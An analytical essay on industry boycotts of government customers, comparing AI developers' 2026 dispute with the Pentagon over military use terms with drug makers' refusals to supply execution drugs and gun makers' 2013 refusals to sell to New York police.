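# Industry-wide boycotts of government customers by technology suppliers and AI developers

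## What it means for suppliers to boycott a government

A supplier boycott of a government happens when several companies refuse to sell to it, or refuse to let it use their product for a certain purpose, to deny it something or change its conduct. In February 2026 the AI industry had to decide whether to start one. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had refused the terms on which the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude. Three rivals, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, were negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, and had to decide whether they could accept those terms.

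The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" of the models it bought, meaning that only the law, not the supplier, would limit what the military did with them. Anthropic held to two red lines, or uses that a supplier forbids whatever the customer offers. These were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

Other industries have taken similar action. Drug makers have kept their products out of American executions, gun makers have refused to sell to New York police, and technology companies have stopped selling to Russia. These refusals work in much the same way despite their very different politics.

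Most writing on boycotts concerns buyers who refuse to deal with a seller. Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, define a market boycott as withdrawing trade from someone because of an objection to their practices, which covers suppliers too. On their account, a boycott works by making those practices less profitable. This applies poorly to governments, because a police force or prison service does not depend on sales, and a supplier who withdraws deprives it of goods, not income. The pressure therefore depends on how much the government needs the product and how hard it is to get elsewhere. Boycotts, as Mills and Saprai put it, "are not like blockades", and those who join one cannot stop another able and willing supplier from providing the product instead.

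Companies' refusals to supply a government can be unilateral, parallel or agreed. A unilateral refusal is one company's decision. In 2018, after thousands of its workers protested, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In a parallel refusal, several companies act at about the same time without an agreement. In one week of June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on supplying facial recognition to American police. In an agreed refusal, companies promise one another to hold out. Members of a trial lawyers' association in Washington, D.C., did this when they together stopped defending poor people accused of crimes until the city raised their fees.

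A single company's refusal to sell is not a boycott, though it can start one. When several companies refuse, it is harder to tell from outside whether they agreed to do so or acted separately. The law firm Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026) proposes testing whether one buyer's refusal depends on the others refusing too, and the test is useful for suppliers as well. A company that would refuse even if every competitor sold is acting independently. If it refuses only because its competitors have promised to, there is an agreement. According to guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), any company may refuse business on its own, but an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott. This is a problem for would-be boycotters, because the company that most needs a promise from its rivals is the one that would gladly sell if they did.

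### Ways of refusing

The least visible way for a supplier to refuse government work is not to bid on it. When the Pentagon ran a contest for software to control autonomous drones, Axios found that xAI was the only developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) bidding outright. OpenAI's part was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and it stayed away from drone control, weapon integration and target selection. A company that does not bid breaks no promise and does not have to give a reason, so outsiders can seldom tell whether it objected to the work or just didn't want it.

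A supplier already under contract can let the contract run out. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019. This also breaks no promise, and it gives the customer months to find another supplier.

A supplier can also keep selling but forbid a use by contract. Anthropic did this with its red lines, which the Pentagon originally agreed to, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). But the supplier then has to find out when the customer breaks the ban. One person close to the negotiations told Axios they doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude, while another insisted that it could.

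A limit built into the product works without the supplier monitoring its use. AI developers train their models to decline certain requests, and Rozenshtein distinguishes these limits from contractual ones by what it takes to remove them. The Pentagon can strike out a contract clause and receive the same model. To remove a trained limit, the developer must retrain the model, and the result looks much more like a new product. Training is imprecise, though, and one of Axios's sources admitted that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations. Suppliers can also remove these limits, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

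Finally, a supplier that runs its product as a service can cut off the customer's account. A gun maker can't do this, because its customer already has the guns. Anthropic has cut off firms with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), estimates in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that this cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Governments have learned to guard against such cutoffs. Project Nimbus, the cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping work under boycott pressure, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. Mills and Saprai propose giving suppliers a qualified legal right to break a contract on grounds of conscience. Without that right,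 a company that stops work midway can expect a claim for breach of contract.

### Three aims

Whether a boycott worked depends on what the boycotters wanted. They might have at least three aims, and a boycott can achieve one while failing completely at another.

Suppliers may want to deny the government a capability. This requires nearly everyone who could supply it to refuse, and a single defection (a decision to sell while others refuse) may be enough to undo the boycott. Denial can still partly succeed if the government gets the product late, pays more, or has to accept something worse. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model of its kind available on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Such disruption harms the government, but only until the replacement is in place.

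Suppliers that boycott a government may want different terms of sale or different laws. In that case they are refusing to sell in order to bargain, and they succeed if the sale goes ahead on their conditions or a legislature makes those conditions law for everybody.

Suppliers may instead want only to keep their own product out of a practice they find wrong. This aim survives if a rival takes over the work, but it fails if the product is resold to the government or the supplier doesn't know where it has gone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts how American forces reportedly used Claude in an operation in Venezuela in January 2026, accessing it through the defense software company Palantir, and how a leak to journalists revealed this in mid-February.

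Amodei's statement of February 26 shows how different these aims can be. He refused to drop the two red lines, said that Anthropic would much prefer to keep serving the military with them in place, and promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider if the Pentagon wanted one. Anthropic was trying to get the Pentagon to accept its terms or, failing that, to avoid taking part in uses it objected to, not to leave the Pentagon without AI. The arrival of a replacement would therefore not mean that Anthropic had failed by its own standard.

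Scholars of state sanctions faced the same confusion and dealt with it by scoring each purpose separately. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* distinguishes coercing the target into changing its behavior, constraining what it can do, and sending a signal about a norm. Research on the United Nations' targeted sanctions found that coercion worked 10 percent of the time, and constraining or signaling 27 percent. Those percentages are a poor guide to company boycotts, because companies have nothing like a state's power over trade and their customers are rarely rebel groups. The scoring method roughly carries over, since winning terms is a form of coercion and denying a capability is a form of constraint. Keeping one's own product out has no exact equivalent, because a state imposing sanctions usually wants to affect the target or onlookers.

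Two of their other findings should hold for suppliers. Embargoes have more impact when the target cannot replace the goods. Targets also adjust over time, which is why about 40 percent of the successes in changing behavior came in the first year.

Philosophers disagree about whether a refusal can be justified if it has no chance of changing what the government does. In *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser start from a list of conditions modeled on just war theory: a morally important cause, proportionate harm, the exhaustion of gentler methods, public demands that the target could meet, and a plausible path to success. Mills and Saprai reject the last condition. They argue that if a boycott is permissible only when it is likely to work, each participant's freedom to act on conscience depends on what everyone else decides. They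 instead base the right to refuse on personal integrity, which also covers symbolic boycotts.

Separating the aims of a boycott narrows the disagreement. Lechterman and colleagues themselves distinguish private choices to avoid a practice from public campaigns to change other people's behavior. Campaigns burden others, so they need some prospect of a result. A company that only wants to keep its own product out of executions has less to prove than one trying to end them. The drug makers, the gun makers and the AI developers should therefore each be judged on three separate questions: whether the government went without the product, whether the terms or the law changed, and whether the refusing companies' own products stayed out of the uses they opposed.

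### The government as customer

Like a commercial customer, a government that loses a supplier can look for another one, offer more money, or sue, but it can also change the rules under which the supplier operates.

A government can pass laws against boycotters. By 2023, 35 American states had passed bills against boycotts of Israel, and some of these laws made it illegal for government contractors to take part in one, as Masalmeh (2023) describes in *The Journal of Corporation Law*. A government can also set terms for a whole class of purchases at once, so a supplier that dislikes a term cannot negotiate it away with a single office. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, adopted a standard clause on the data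 that agencies put into language models, effective for new solicitations from October 19, 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Governments can also bring legal cases against suppliers. When the Washington trial lawyers held out for higher fees, their customer was the city, but the FTC, a federal agency, brought the case against them, and the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's ruling in 1990. A government can keep a company from doing business with others, too. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon turned to a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that excludes a company's products from certain government systems and contracts.

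The government's most unusual power is compulsion. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president two powers that Rozenshtein distinguishes. The president can require a company to fill government orders first for something it already sells, and agencies do this routinely. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on conditions the government chooses. This second power has seen little use since the 1950s, and its limits are uncertain. Defying a valid order is a crime, but by default the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, so the right to reject an order for Claude without its contractual limits would depend largely on whether that is the same product or a new one.

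Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic on February 24. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change behavior. Congress keeps postponing the act's expiry. The act was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* describes a bill that extends it to December 11. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would add five years.

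A supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts a limit that the government itself writes and interprets. Amodei objected to this, noting that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with the records.

A serious argument against such boycotts is that an elected government has a claim, which no company has, to decide how it polices and defends a country. Lechterman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Waheed Hussain, raise the general worry that boycotts let those with the most market power settle questions that citizens ought to settle as equals. The Pentagon argues that military decisions belong to the military, not to executives in Silicon Valley. Amodei accepts this, and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular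 operation. Rozenshtein blames Congress, which has set no substantive rules for military AI and so left the matter to a contract dispute.

### Who supplies AI

Whether AI companies could deny a government anything depends on how many there are and where each one sits in the supply chain. The few developers of frontier models are at the top, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are below them, renting out computing power and reselling other developers' models along with their own. Integrators such as Palantir build a model into software for a particular customer, which is how Claude first got onto classified networks. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, so a refusal by its model division would not by itself end the government's access to its servers.

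The Pentagon's agreements of May 1, 2026 show how many suppliers a boycott would have to include. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection to deploy AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle hours later. These companies provide different kinds of technology. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as sources of models, and Amazon and Microsoft as sources of infrastructure.

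The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection as a maker of open-source AI, and openness limits what a refusal can do. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer cannot cut off a user's access or see what the user does. It can attach a license, but a government that ignores the license can still run the model.

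American agencies face some restrictions on which downloadable AI models they can use. In late 2026, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended open-weight models to agencies as a cheaper option that they can host themselves. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, he added that foreign developers build many of these models, which restricts their use in government, and that American companies have begun to release more of their own.

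## Drug makers and American executions, from 2010

Before 2010, American prisons could get execution drugs through ordinary medical wholesalers. Most lethal injections up to 2009 used the same three drugs, according to *Behind the Curtain*, Konrad's report for the Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that collects data on capital punishment and criticizes how states carry it out. Sodium thiopental, a barbiturate, was meant to make the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralyzed the body, and potassium chloride then stopped the heart. The manufacturers sold all three as medicines, and hardly anyone asked how prisons got them.

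Some manufacturers had already objected. Abbott Laboratories said in December 2001 that it had asked prison departments not to use its thiopental in executions. Lain's 2026 essay *Lethal Injection Then and Now* explains that such requests changed nothing because the companies' distribution was so loose that states could keep buying the drugs.

### How the supply closed

The shortage began in 2010, when the only American manufacturer of thiopental moved its production to Italy after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found numerous deficiencies at its aging plant in North Carolina. Italian officials refused to license the new plant unless the company guaranteed that none of its drugs would be used in executions, and they threatened to hold it liable if any were. The Italian plant did not replace the lost American production.

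Some states had found thiopental in Britain. Arizona and Georgia bought theirs from a London distributor that operated from the back of a driving school. When the British government learned of the trade, it banned exports of thiopental to the United States. A spokesperson said that Britain had been selling the drug there only for executions. In December 2011, the European Union began requiring companies in member countries to get authorization before exporting execution drugs.

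European export rules did not cover drugs made and sold in the United States, so only the manufacturers could keep those drugs out of prisons. Over the next few years, every major company whose products states used in lethal injections tightened its distribution, ending with Pfizer in May 2016. After that, according to Reprieve, a London group that campaigns against the death penalty, no FDA-approved maker of a possible execution drug still allowed its sale for that purpose. Konrad counted more than fifty manufacturers that had taken steps to block such sales by August 2018.

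Investors had given drug makers a reason to act. In 2014, an investment firm sold $70 million of Mylan shares after Mylan could not guarantee that its products would stay out of executions. The firm's spokesperson explained that its clients would object to owning part of such a company.

### How the companies enforced it

Manufacturers relied on contracts because they could not just stop making drugs that hospitals need. A manufacturer typically sells to a distributor, which sells to hospitals and pharmacies. In an end-user agreement, which the prison does not sign, the distributor promises not to supply the drug for executions. A state that wants the drug for executions therefore has to deceive a distributor or find one willing to break its promise.

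By Lain's count, at least six states deceived sellers to get drugs. In Ohio, a prison official emailed colleagues telling them to say they were from the Department of Mental Health and not to mention corrections. When companies found out about such purchases, they wrote to the states demanding their drugs back, and from 2017 they also sued.

The first suit failed. McKesson, one of the country's largest distributors, sued to recover the paralytic drug it had sold to Arkansas. It alleged that prison officials had ordered the drug under their medical director's license and had it sent to a health-care facility so that the sale would look medical. Fresenius Kabi and West-Ward, which made the other two execution drugs, filed a supporting brief warning that diverting medicines to prisons could leave patients without them. A trial judge issued a temporary restraining order, but the Arkansas Supreme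 Court vacated it, removed the judge from the case, and lifted a second order from the judge who took over. Arkansas, whose drugs were close to expiring, then used McKesson's drug to execute four men in eight days in April 2017.

Alvogen did better against Nevada the following year. It accused the state of defrauding its distributor to get midazolam, a sedative. Nevada had the drug delivered to an address more than 200 miles from the prison. The trial court found that Nevada had acted in bad faith, accepted that Alvogen could lose customers and investors over the sale, and barred the state from using the drug in its next execution. Nevada appealed, but the prisoner killed himself and the drug expired. Another manufacturer, Hikma, demanded its drugs back from Nevada in 2021, but they also expired before the dispute went any further.

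Nevada's lawyer had exaggerated in telling the court that if companies could bring such suits, "the death penalty is effectively dead." Arkansas had already shown that a state's own courts might let it keep the drugs, and a lawsuit works only if the manufacturer knows the state has its product.

The drug makers did not need an agreement to stop selling drugs for executions, and by Orrick's test they seem to have acted independently. The United States carried out only 52 executions in 2009, so sales to prisons were probably worth almost nothing to a company of Pfizer's size, while one news story about its drugs killing a prisoner could drive away investors. A company that kept selling after its rivals stopped would have gained a few small orders and received all of the bad publicity. Because the companies apparently refused without an agreement, they never had to find out whether antitrust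 law would have allowed one.

### What the states did instead

When states could no longer buy execution drugs from Britain, they kept looking abroad. Nebraska bought from Harris Pharma, an Indian company consisting of one man, Chris Harris, who resold another firm's products as his own. Texas and Arizona ordered from him too, despite an FDA warning that importing the drugs would break federal law, and their shipments were stopped at the border. States also swapped drugs with one another.

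From 2011 to August 2018, states also used eight drugs that they had never used in executions before, including pentobarbital, another barbiturate, and midazolam. Midazolam caused the most problems. In April 2014, Oklahoma officials declared Clayton Lockett unconscious, but he then spoke, grimaced and kicked. He died of a heart attack 43 minutes after the execution began. Eyewitnesses reported gasping, convulsions or similar problems at seven of the eleven midazolam executions in 2017.

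States also got around the manufacturers by buying from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. These small businesses make the drugs themselves, so manufacturers' distribution contracts do not bind them and the large companies cannot easily stop them. They are not always good suppliers. The pharmacy that supplied Missouri had 1,892 regulatory violations. They can also charge what they like. Idaho officials chartered a plane to another state and paid $15,000 in cash for drugs. The exchange allegedly took place in a Walmart parking lot, though Idaho denies that detail.

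Secrecy then made all of these sources safer to use. From January 2011 to August 2018, thirteen states passed laws to conceal information about executions. Oklahoma was first, in 2011, and Arkansas, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and Wyoming followed in 2015. Most of the laws hide who makes or supplies the drugs, and eleven of the thirteen allow no exceptions, even for a prisoner's lawsuit. Other states stretched older laws or rules to do the same. Seventeen states carried out lethal injections in that period, and all of them except Delaware, which no longer has an active death penalty, restrict what the public can learn about the drugs.

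Officials defended these laws as protection for suppliers. A North Carolina legislator said that drug makers feared demonstrators at their door. Konrad replies that the large manufacturers never wanted this protection, and that the laws exist to stop them from learning where their medicines have gone. I think both descriptions can be true, for different sellers.

Secrecy about who supplies execution drugs protects small pharmacies that are willing to sell them from protest. Bad publicity is the main deterrent to breaking the boycott in this industry, and secrecy removes most of it. Secrecy also prevents large manufacturers that refuse to sell from tracking their own products, and prevents outsiders from checking how far those companies' drugs stayed out of executions.

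Secrecy laws have since become harsher. Under a 2019 Arkansas law, anyone who recklessly reveals which company's drugs the state uses in executions can go to prison for six years. Kentucky and Idaho expanded secrecy around executions again in 2026, according to Davis Vanguard's *American Juries Continue to Reject Death Penalty as States Expand Secrecy* (2026). Kentucky's legislature overrode the governor's veto to let prisons write execution procedures without the usual public rulemaking, although the state has executed nobody since 2008.

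Some states also turned to methods that need no drugs. In January 2024, Alabama became the first government in the world to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas, which kills by depriving the body of oxygen. States used nitrogen five times in 2025. South Carolina shot three prisoners that year, the first executions by firing squad since 2010. All three had chosen that method. North Carolina, which has not executed anyone since 2006, widened its list of permitted methods. On December 5, 2026, soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas shot Nidal Hasan, who had murdered 13 people there in 2009 (U.S. Army, *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan*, 2026). It was the first military execution since at least 1977.

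### Executions from 2009 to 2026

The yearly totals through 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). For 2026, *Florida Realiza Ejecución 21 y Rompe Récord de Penas de Muerte* (2026), from the Mexican news outlet N+, gives 40 executions up to December 1, and Hasan's execution brings the total to 41.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
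|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | 41 (to December 5) |

The low totals for 2020 and 2021 include 13 federal executions from the last months of Donald Trump's first term. The states executed only 15 people in those two years, when the pandemic was also causing delays.

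The drug shortage cannot explain the whole decline in executions. They fell from a peak of 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, before any drug ran short, and that fall was slightly more than half of the total drop to the low of 2021.

*Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (Berger, 2020) attributes much of the later decline in executions to problems with lethal injection. It cites another scholar's count of twelve states where such problems had put executions on hold. Ohio, for example, executed nobody between early 2014 and 2017 while it struggled to get drugs (Pew Research Center, 2016). By 2018 it had scheduled more than twenty executions for the next few years, but it stopped executions in 2019 over fears that its new drugs caused a torturous death.

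Ohio's history also shows why it is hard to separate the effects of the shortage from those of the courts. The Supreme Court upheld states' lethal injection procedures in 2008, 2015 and 2019, and Berger concludes that courts have played "only a bit part" in the decline. But the shortage pushed states toward untested drugs, and when some of those executions went badly, prisoners had new grounds to sue. Arizona took nearly two hours to execute Joseph Wood. A lawsuit followed, and the state had not attempted another execution by August 2018.

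Juries have also imposed fewer death sentences, for reasons that have little to do with drugs. The number fell from 315 in 1996 to about 30 in 2016. In *The Death Penalty in 2016* (2016), published when executions hit a 25-year low, the director of the Death Penalty Information Center pointed to worries about innocence, cost and discrimination, and to life without parole as an alternative. But fewer death sentences take a long time to reduce executions, and states in the 2010s were not short of prisoners to execute. Prisoners executed in 2026 had committed their crimes an average of 29 years earlier, and about 2,000 people remain on death row.

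Political will probably matters more than either. Berger notes that some states kept executing people regularly throughout the shortage, so the drugs were never impossible to get. Where voters only mildly support capital punishment, officials have little reason to work hard to get the drugs, and a shortage gives them a respectable excuse for not carrying out executions. Twenty states executed at least one person between 2016 and August 18, 2026, according to *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026). Texas, Florida and Alabama carried out 148 of the roughly 255 executions.

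The surge of 2025 and 2026 fits this explanation. Most of it came from Florida, which executed one person in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and carried out its 21st execution of 2026 on December 1 (Fischer and Boone 2026, *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year for the state*). Outside Florida, executions rose only from 24 to 28 in 2025, and had reached 20 in 2026 by December 5. Dallas (2026), in *There was a surge in executions in 2025*, also attributes the surge to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for the death penalty and the end of pauses in states such as Arizona. Trump told the Justice Department to help states carry out executions (The Week, *The return of executions*). The Supreme Court refused every request to postpone an execution in 2025 (Death Penalty Information Center 2025, *DPI Year End Report 2025*).

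These states had no trouble finding drugs. Lethal injection accounted for 39 of the 47 executions in 2025 and for all of the first 40 in 2026. If the drug makers aimed to deny governments the means to execute, their refusal worked for years in states like Ohio but failed in Florida and Texas.

### Who caused the shortage

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, call European governments "the true change agents." For decades, those governments had filed briefs at the Supreme Court, petitioned governors and refused to extradite murder suspects without a promise that they would not face execution. American practice changed only when the supply of drugs was stopped. The order of events supports this view, since companies like Abbott had objected for years but tightened their distribution only after Italy, Britain and the European Union acted.

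Berger finds this explanation too simple. He lists doctors, nurses, investors, drug regulators, defense lawyers and reporters alongside the drug companies and European governments. Most of them followed the rules and interests of their own profession, and many took no position on capital punishment. They seldom coordinated, and some kept their distance from the others to protect their institutions.

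In *Glossip v. Gross*, the 2015 case about Oklahoma's use of midazolam, the Supreme Court majority blamed anti-death-penalty activists for the states' difficulties in getting execution drugs. At the hearing, Justice Samuel Alito spoke of a "guerilla war against the death penalty." Berger accepts that campaigners played a part but considers this explanation badly incomplete. Mylan's experience supports his view, because the investment firm that sold its Mylan shares was worried about its own clients.

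Gibson and Lain explain well how the shortage began, but Berger better explains why it lasted and spread. European export rules did not require Pfizer to control what it sold inside the United States, yet Pfizer did so five years after thiopental had run out.

Lain's 2026 essay examines how the shortage affected the death penalty. States adopted lethal injection because it looked peaceful, and she argues that its failures have helped the movement to abolish capital punishment. Botched executions and bizarre drug deals kept the subject in the news, made states look untrustworthy, and brought drug companies, doctors and the press into conflict with prisons. She concedes that the companies object only to the use of their own products, not to the death penalty.

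The evidence for her argument is mixed. Eight states have abolished the death penalty since 2011, and Gallup polls show support for it at its lowest in five decades, but both trends began before the shortage. Her claim that lethal injection has brought the death penalty "to its knees" is also hard to reconcile with the 47 executions in 2025.

### Whether the refusal made executions worse

Alito complained in 2015 that the campaign kept states from getting drugs that could kill with little or no pain. If so, the manufacturers' refusal to supply those drugs left prisoners worse off. Results with the substitute drugs give this view some support. Scholars estimate that more than 7 percent of lethal injections up to 2010 went wrong, and in 2022 about a third did. The two figures come from different counts, however, and may not use the same standard.

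The boycott could also weaken prisoners' legal challenges. A prisoner who challenges a method of execution must show that it will cause severe pain and that a less painful alternative is available to the state. If manufacturers withhold the better anesthetic, it may no longer count as available, and the prisoner can lose the case as a result.

Lain argues that lethal injection was never humane. The paralytic drug kept prisoners still, so witnesses could not see whether they were in pain. A 2020 study of autopsies found fluid in the lungs in 84 percent of cases, which Lain compares to drowning. Earlier executions may therefore have seemed more humane than they were. New drugs also don't explain every failure. In 2026, Tennessee called off the execution of Tony Carruthers because staff could not set the intravenous lines.

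The argument is weaker for nitrogen and firing squads. The three prisoners South Carolina shot had chosen that method. Alabama adopted nitrogen after repeated failures with lethal injection, including a three-hour execution in 2022. Nitrogen also caused problems, and Anthony Boyd's execution in 2025 took nearly 40 minutes. In June 2026, a federal court barred Alabama from using nitrogen on Jeffery Lee, ruling that it was cruel and unusual punishment. The state obtained a new warrant and executed him by lethal injection that September, so it evidently had the drugs by then.

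## Gun makers and the New York police, 2013

In 2002, Ronnie Barrett went to a Los Angeles city council meeting to oppose a proposed ban on .50-caliber rifles, which his Tennessee company makes. A police officer sat at the front with a Barrett rifle as an exhibit. After the meeting, Barrett found that the Los Angeles police had sent him another of their rifles for repair. That December he wrote to the police chief that he would neither sell nor service rifles for "those seeking to infringe upon the Constitution." Gun Owners of America's *Barrett Firearms Deserves Our Support* reprints the letter, in which he also reminded the chief that police had depended on private companies for all their guns since the federal government closed its Springfield Armory in 1968.

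California then banned .50-caliber rifles statewide from January 1, 2005, as the California Department of Justice told dealers and police chiefs in *50 BMG Rifles* (2004). Police could still buy the rifles from other makers, but Barrett extended his boycott to every agency of the California government. Both the ban and the boycott outlasted his ownership of the company. When an Australian defense contractor bought Barrett Firearms years later, its chief executive told the staff to change nothing.

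New York gave other gun companies the same grievance. In December 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Barack Obama failed to get new gun laws through Congress, but states make much of American gun policy, as *New York State and the New York SAFE Act* (Spitzer, 2015) points out. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed New York's SAFE Act on January 15, 2013. It banned the sale of magazines holding more than seven rounds and of AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles, which the law calls assault weapons, but police could still buy both.

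### What the companies refused to sell

Gun companies began adopting a rule against selling police anything that a private citizen in the same state could not own. EFI, a small maker of long-range rifles, already applied the rule to California, Chicago and Washington, D.C., and now added New York. LaRue Tactical, a Texas rifle maker, announced on February 8 that it would treat police customers as though the laws for civilians applied to them. Supporters called this closing the "police loophole."

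New Yorkers could still own pistols and many rifles, so a company could follow the rule and keep selling those to the police. Some companies went further. Olympic Arms, which makes AR-15s in Washington State, dropped every New York agency, police officer and state employee as a customer. Barrett also cut off the legislators who had voted for the law, according to Guns & Ammo's *How Gun Companies are Standing Up for the Second Amendment*. Trident Armory canceled its contracts with all American government agencies, including those in states with no such ban. West Fork Armory stopped both selling guns to New York's police and repairing the ones they had, which is as close as a gun maker can come to cutting off a product it has already delivered.

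Most of these companies wanted the law repealed, and several said so. Smith Enterprise of Arizona wrote to Cuomo that it would reopen sales to his agencies once New York changed its gun laws. Police chiefs could not repeal the SAFE Act, so the plan depended on police who could not get equipment complaining to politicians with the power to repeal it.

### How the list grew

The boycott spread through public lists. TheBlaze's *Group of Second Amendment-Supporting Gun Makers Now Refusing to Sell Arms* (2013), published on February 15, began with four companies and soon added two more. Five days later, TheBlaze's *Have Any More Gun Makers Stopped Selling To Anti-Gun States?* (2013) counted at least 18. Hammer (2013), a former president of the National Rifle Association (NRA), repeated a count of 44 on February 25, and The Washington Times (2013) put the number above 100 on March 4. The total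 reached 142 by late March and then stalled. A Florida maker joined in April, but that summer Orchid Advisors, a consultancy for the gun industry, still put the total at about 140.

Gun owners did most of the organizing. Sean Sorrentino, a gun-rights advocate in North Carolina, kept a tally on a blog, and supporters set up the website ThePoliceLoophole.com. A Reddit user sorted companies into those that had joined, those for readers to email, and those that had refused. The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, supplied a form for emailing companies, a sample letter, and a list of street addresses.

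The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, stayed out, telling The Washington Times that it could not promote the protest because of antitrust concerns. The companies seem to have made no agreement with one another. DoubleStar, a Kentucky rifle maker, and several other companies said publicly that they hoped others would follow, but none made its own refusal depend on that. By Orrick's test this was a parallel refusal, and customers did the coordinating, which would have been legally risky for the companies.

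### Who did not join

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) recommended pistols from Glock, Smith & Wesson and SIG Sauer to its officers. None of the three manufacturers joined the boycott. TheBlaze asked them all whether they would change their policy on police sales and got no reply. The gun-owner group Guns Save Lives urged its followers to write to them, and The Truth About Guns, a gun news site, predicted that they would join because gun owners were moving toward boycotting any company that did not.

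That was a serious threat in principle, because gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson after it agreed with the Clinton administration to limit some sales. But in early 2013, buyers who feared new bans were ordering guns faster than factories could make them. Smith & Wesson had $332.7 million in unfilled orders, nearly double the figure for 2011, so it could lose many angry customers without selling fewer guns.

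The three manufacturers wanted to keep the New York police as a customer, and the police could not easily stop buying from them. Mayor Michael Bloomberg had acknowledged this mutual dependence earlier, when the New York Post wanted the NYPD to stop buying from Glock because it made large magazines like those used in a mass shooting in Arizona. WNYC's *Bloomberg says boycotting Glocks could be deadly* reports that he refused because the department's two other suppliers made such magazines too.

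ArmaLite, a well-known maker of AR-type rifles, shows how little some entries on the lists meant. A sales representative first called the campaign's emails spam. The company's president, Mark Westrom, then explained that for almost two decades ArmaLite had refused to sell to state governments that denied citizens its rifles. He still sold to individual officers and to departments that supported private ownership. In the statement published by The Truth About Guns, he said that most ArmaLite rifles in police hands belonged to officers who had bought their own. So his refusal covered only the smaller part of his police business. Alex Arms, a dealer, accused him of having no backbone and stopped stocking his rifles. Some campaigners listed ArmaLite among the companies that had refused to join, while Matheson, an Australian gun journalist, counted it among the major suppliers that had joined.

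Westrom also thought it morally wrong to abandon officers, many of them gun owners, over what their legislators had done. Mark Serbu, whose Florida company turned the NYPD away, said he felt bad about doing so. However, the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police had backed the SAFE Act, so police leaders had taken a side on the law.

### What the police went without

In Marketplace's *Some gun makers try to keep their guns out of police hands*, John Grebert, executive director of the police chiefs' association, said police would still get the equipment they needed, though he resented businesses that thought they could bully the police. Robert Lenahan, the police chief at Stony Brook University on Long Island, told the student newspaper The Statesman that the effect on his department was minimal. The department owned its officers' guns and gave new recruits weapons it already had.

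Lenahan's answer points to a difference between guns and execution drugs. The drugs expire, so a prison that can't replace them soon runs out, while a police pistol lasts for years. A boycott of gun sales would therefore have had to last a long time before officers noticed it, and police had other sources of guns in the meantime. Critics quoted by Soldier Systems, a military equipment site, pointed out that the federal government was offering state police its surplus M16A2 rifles.

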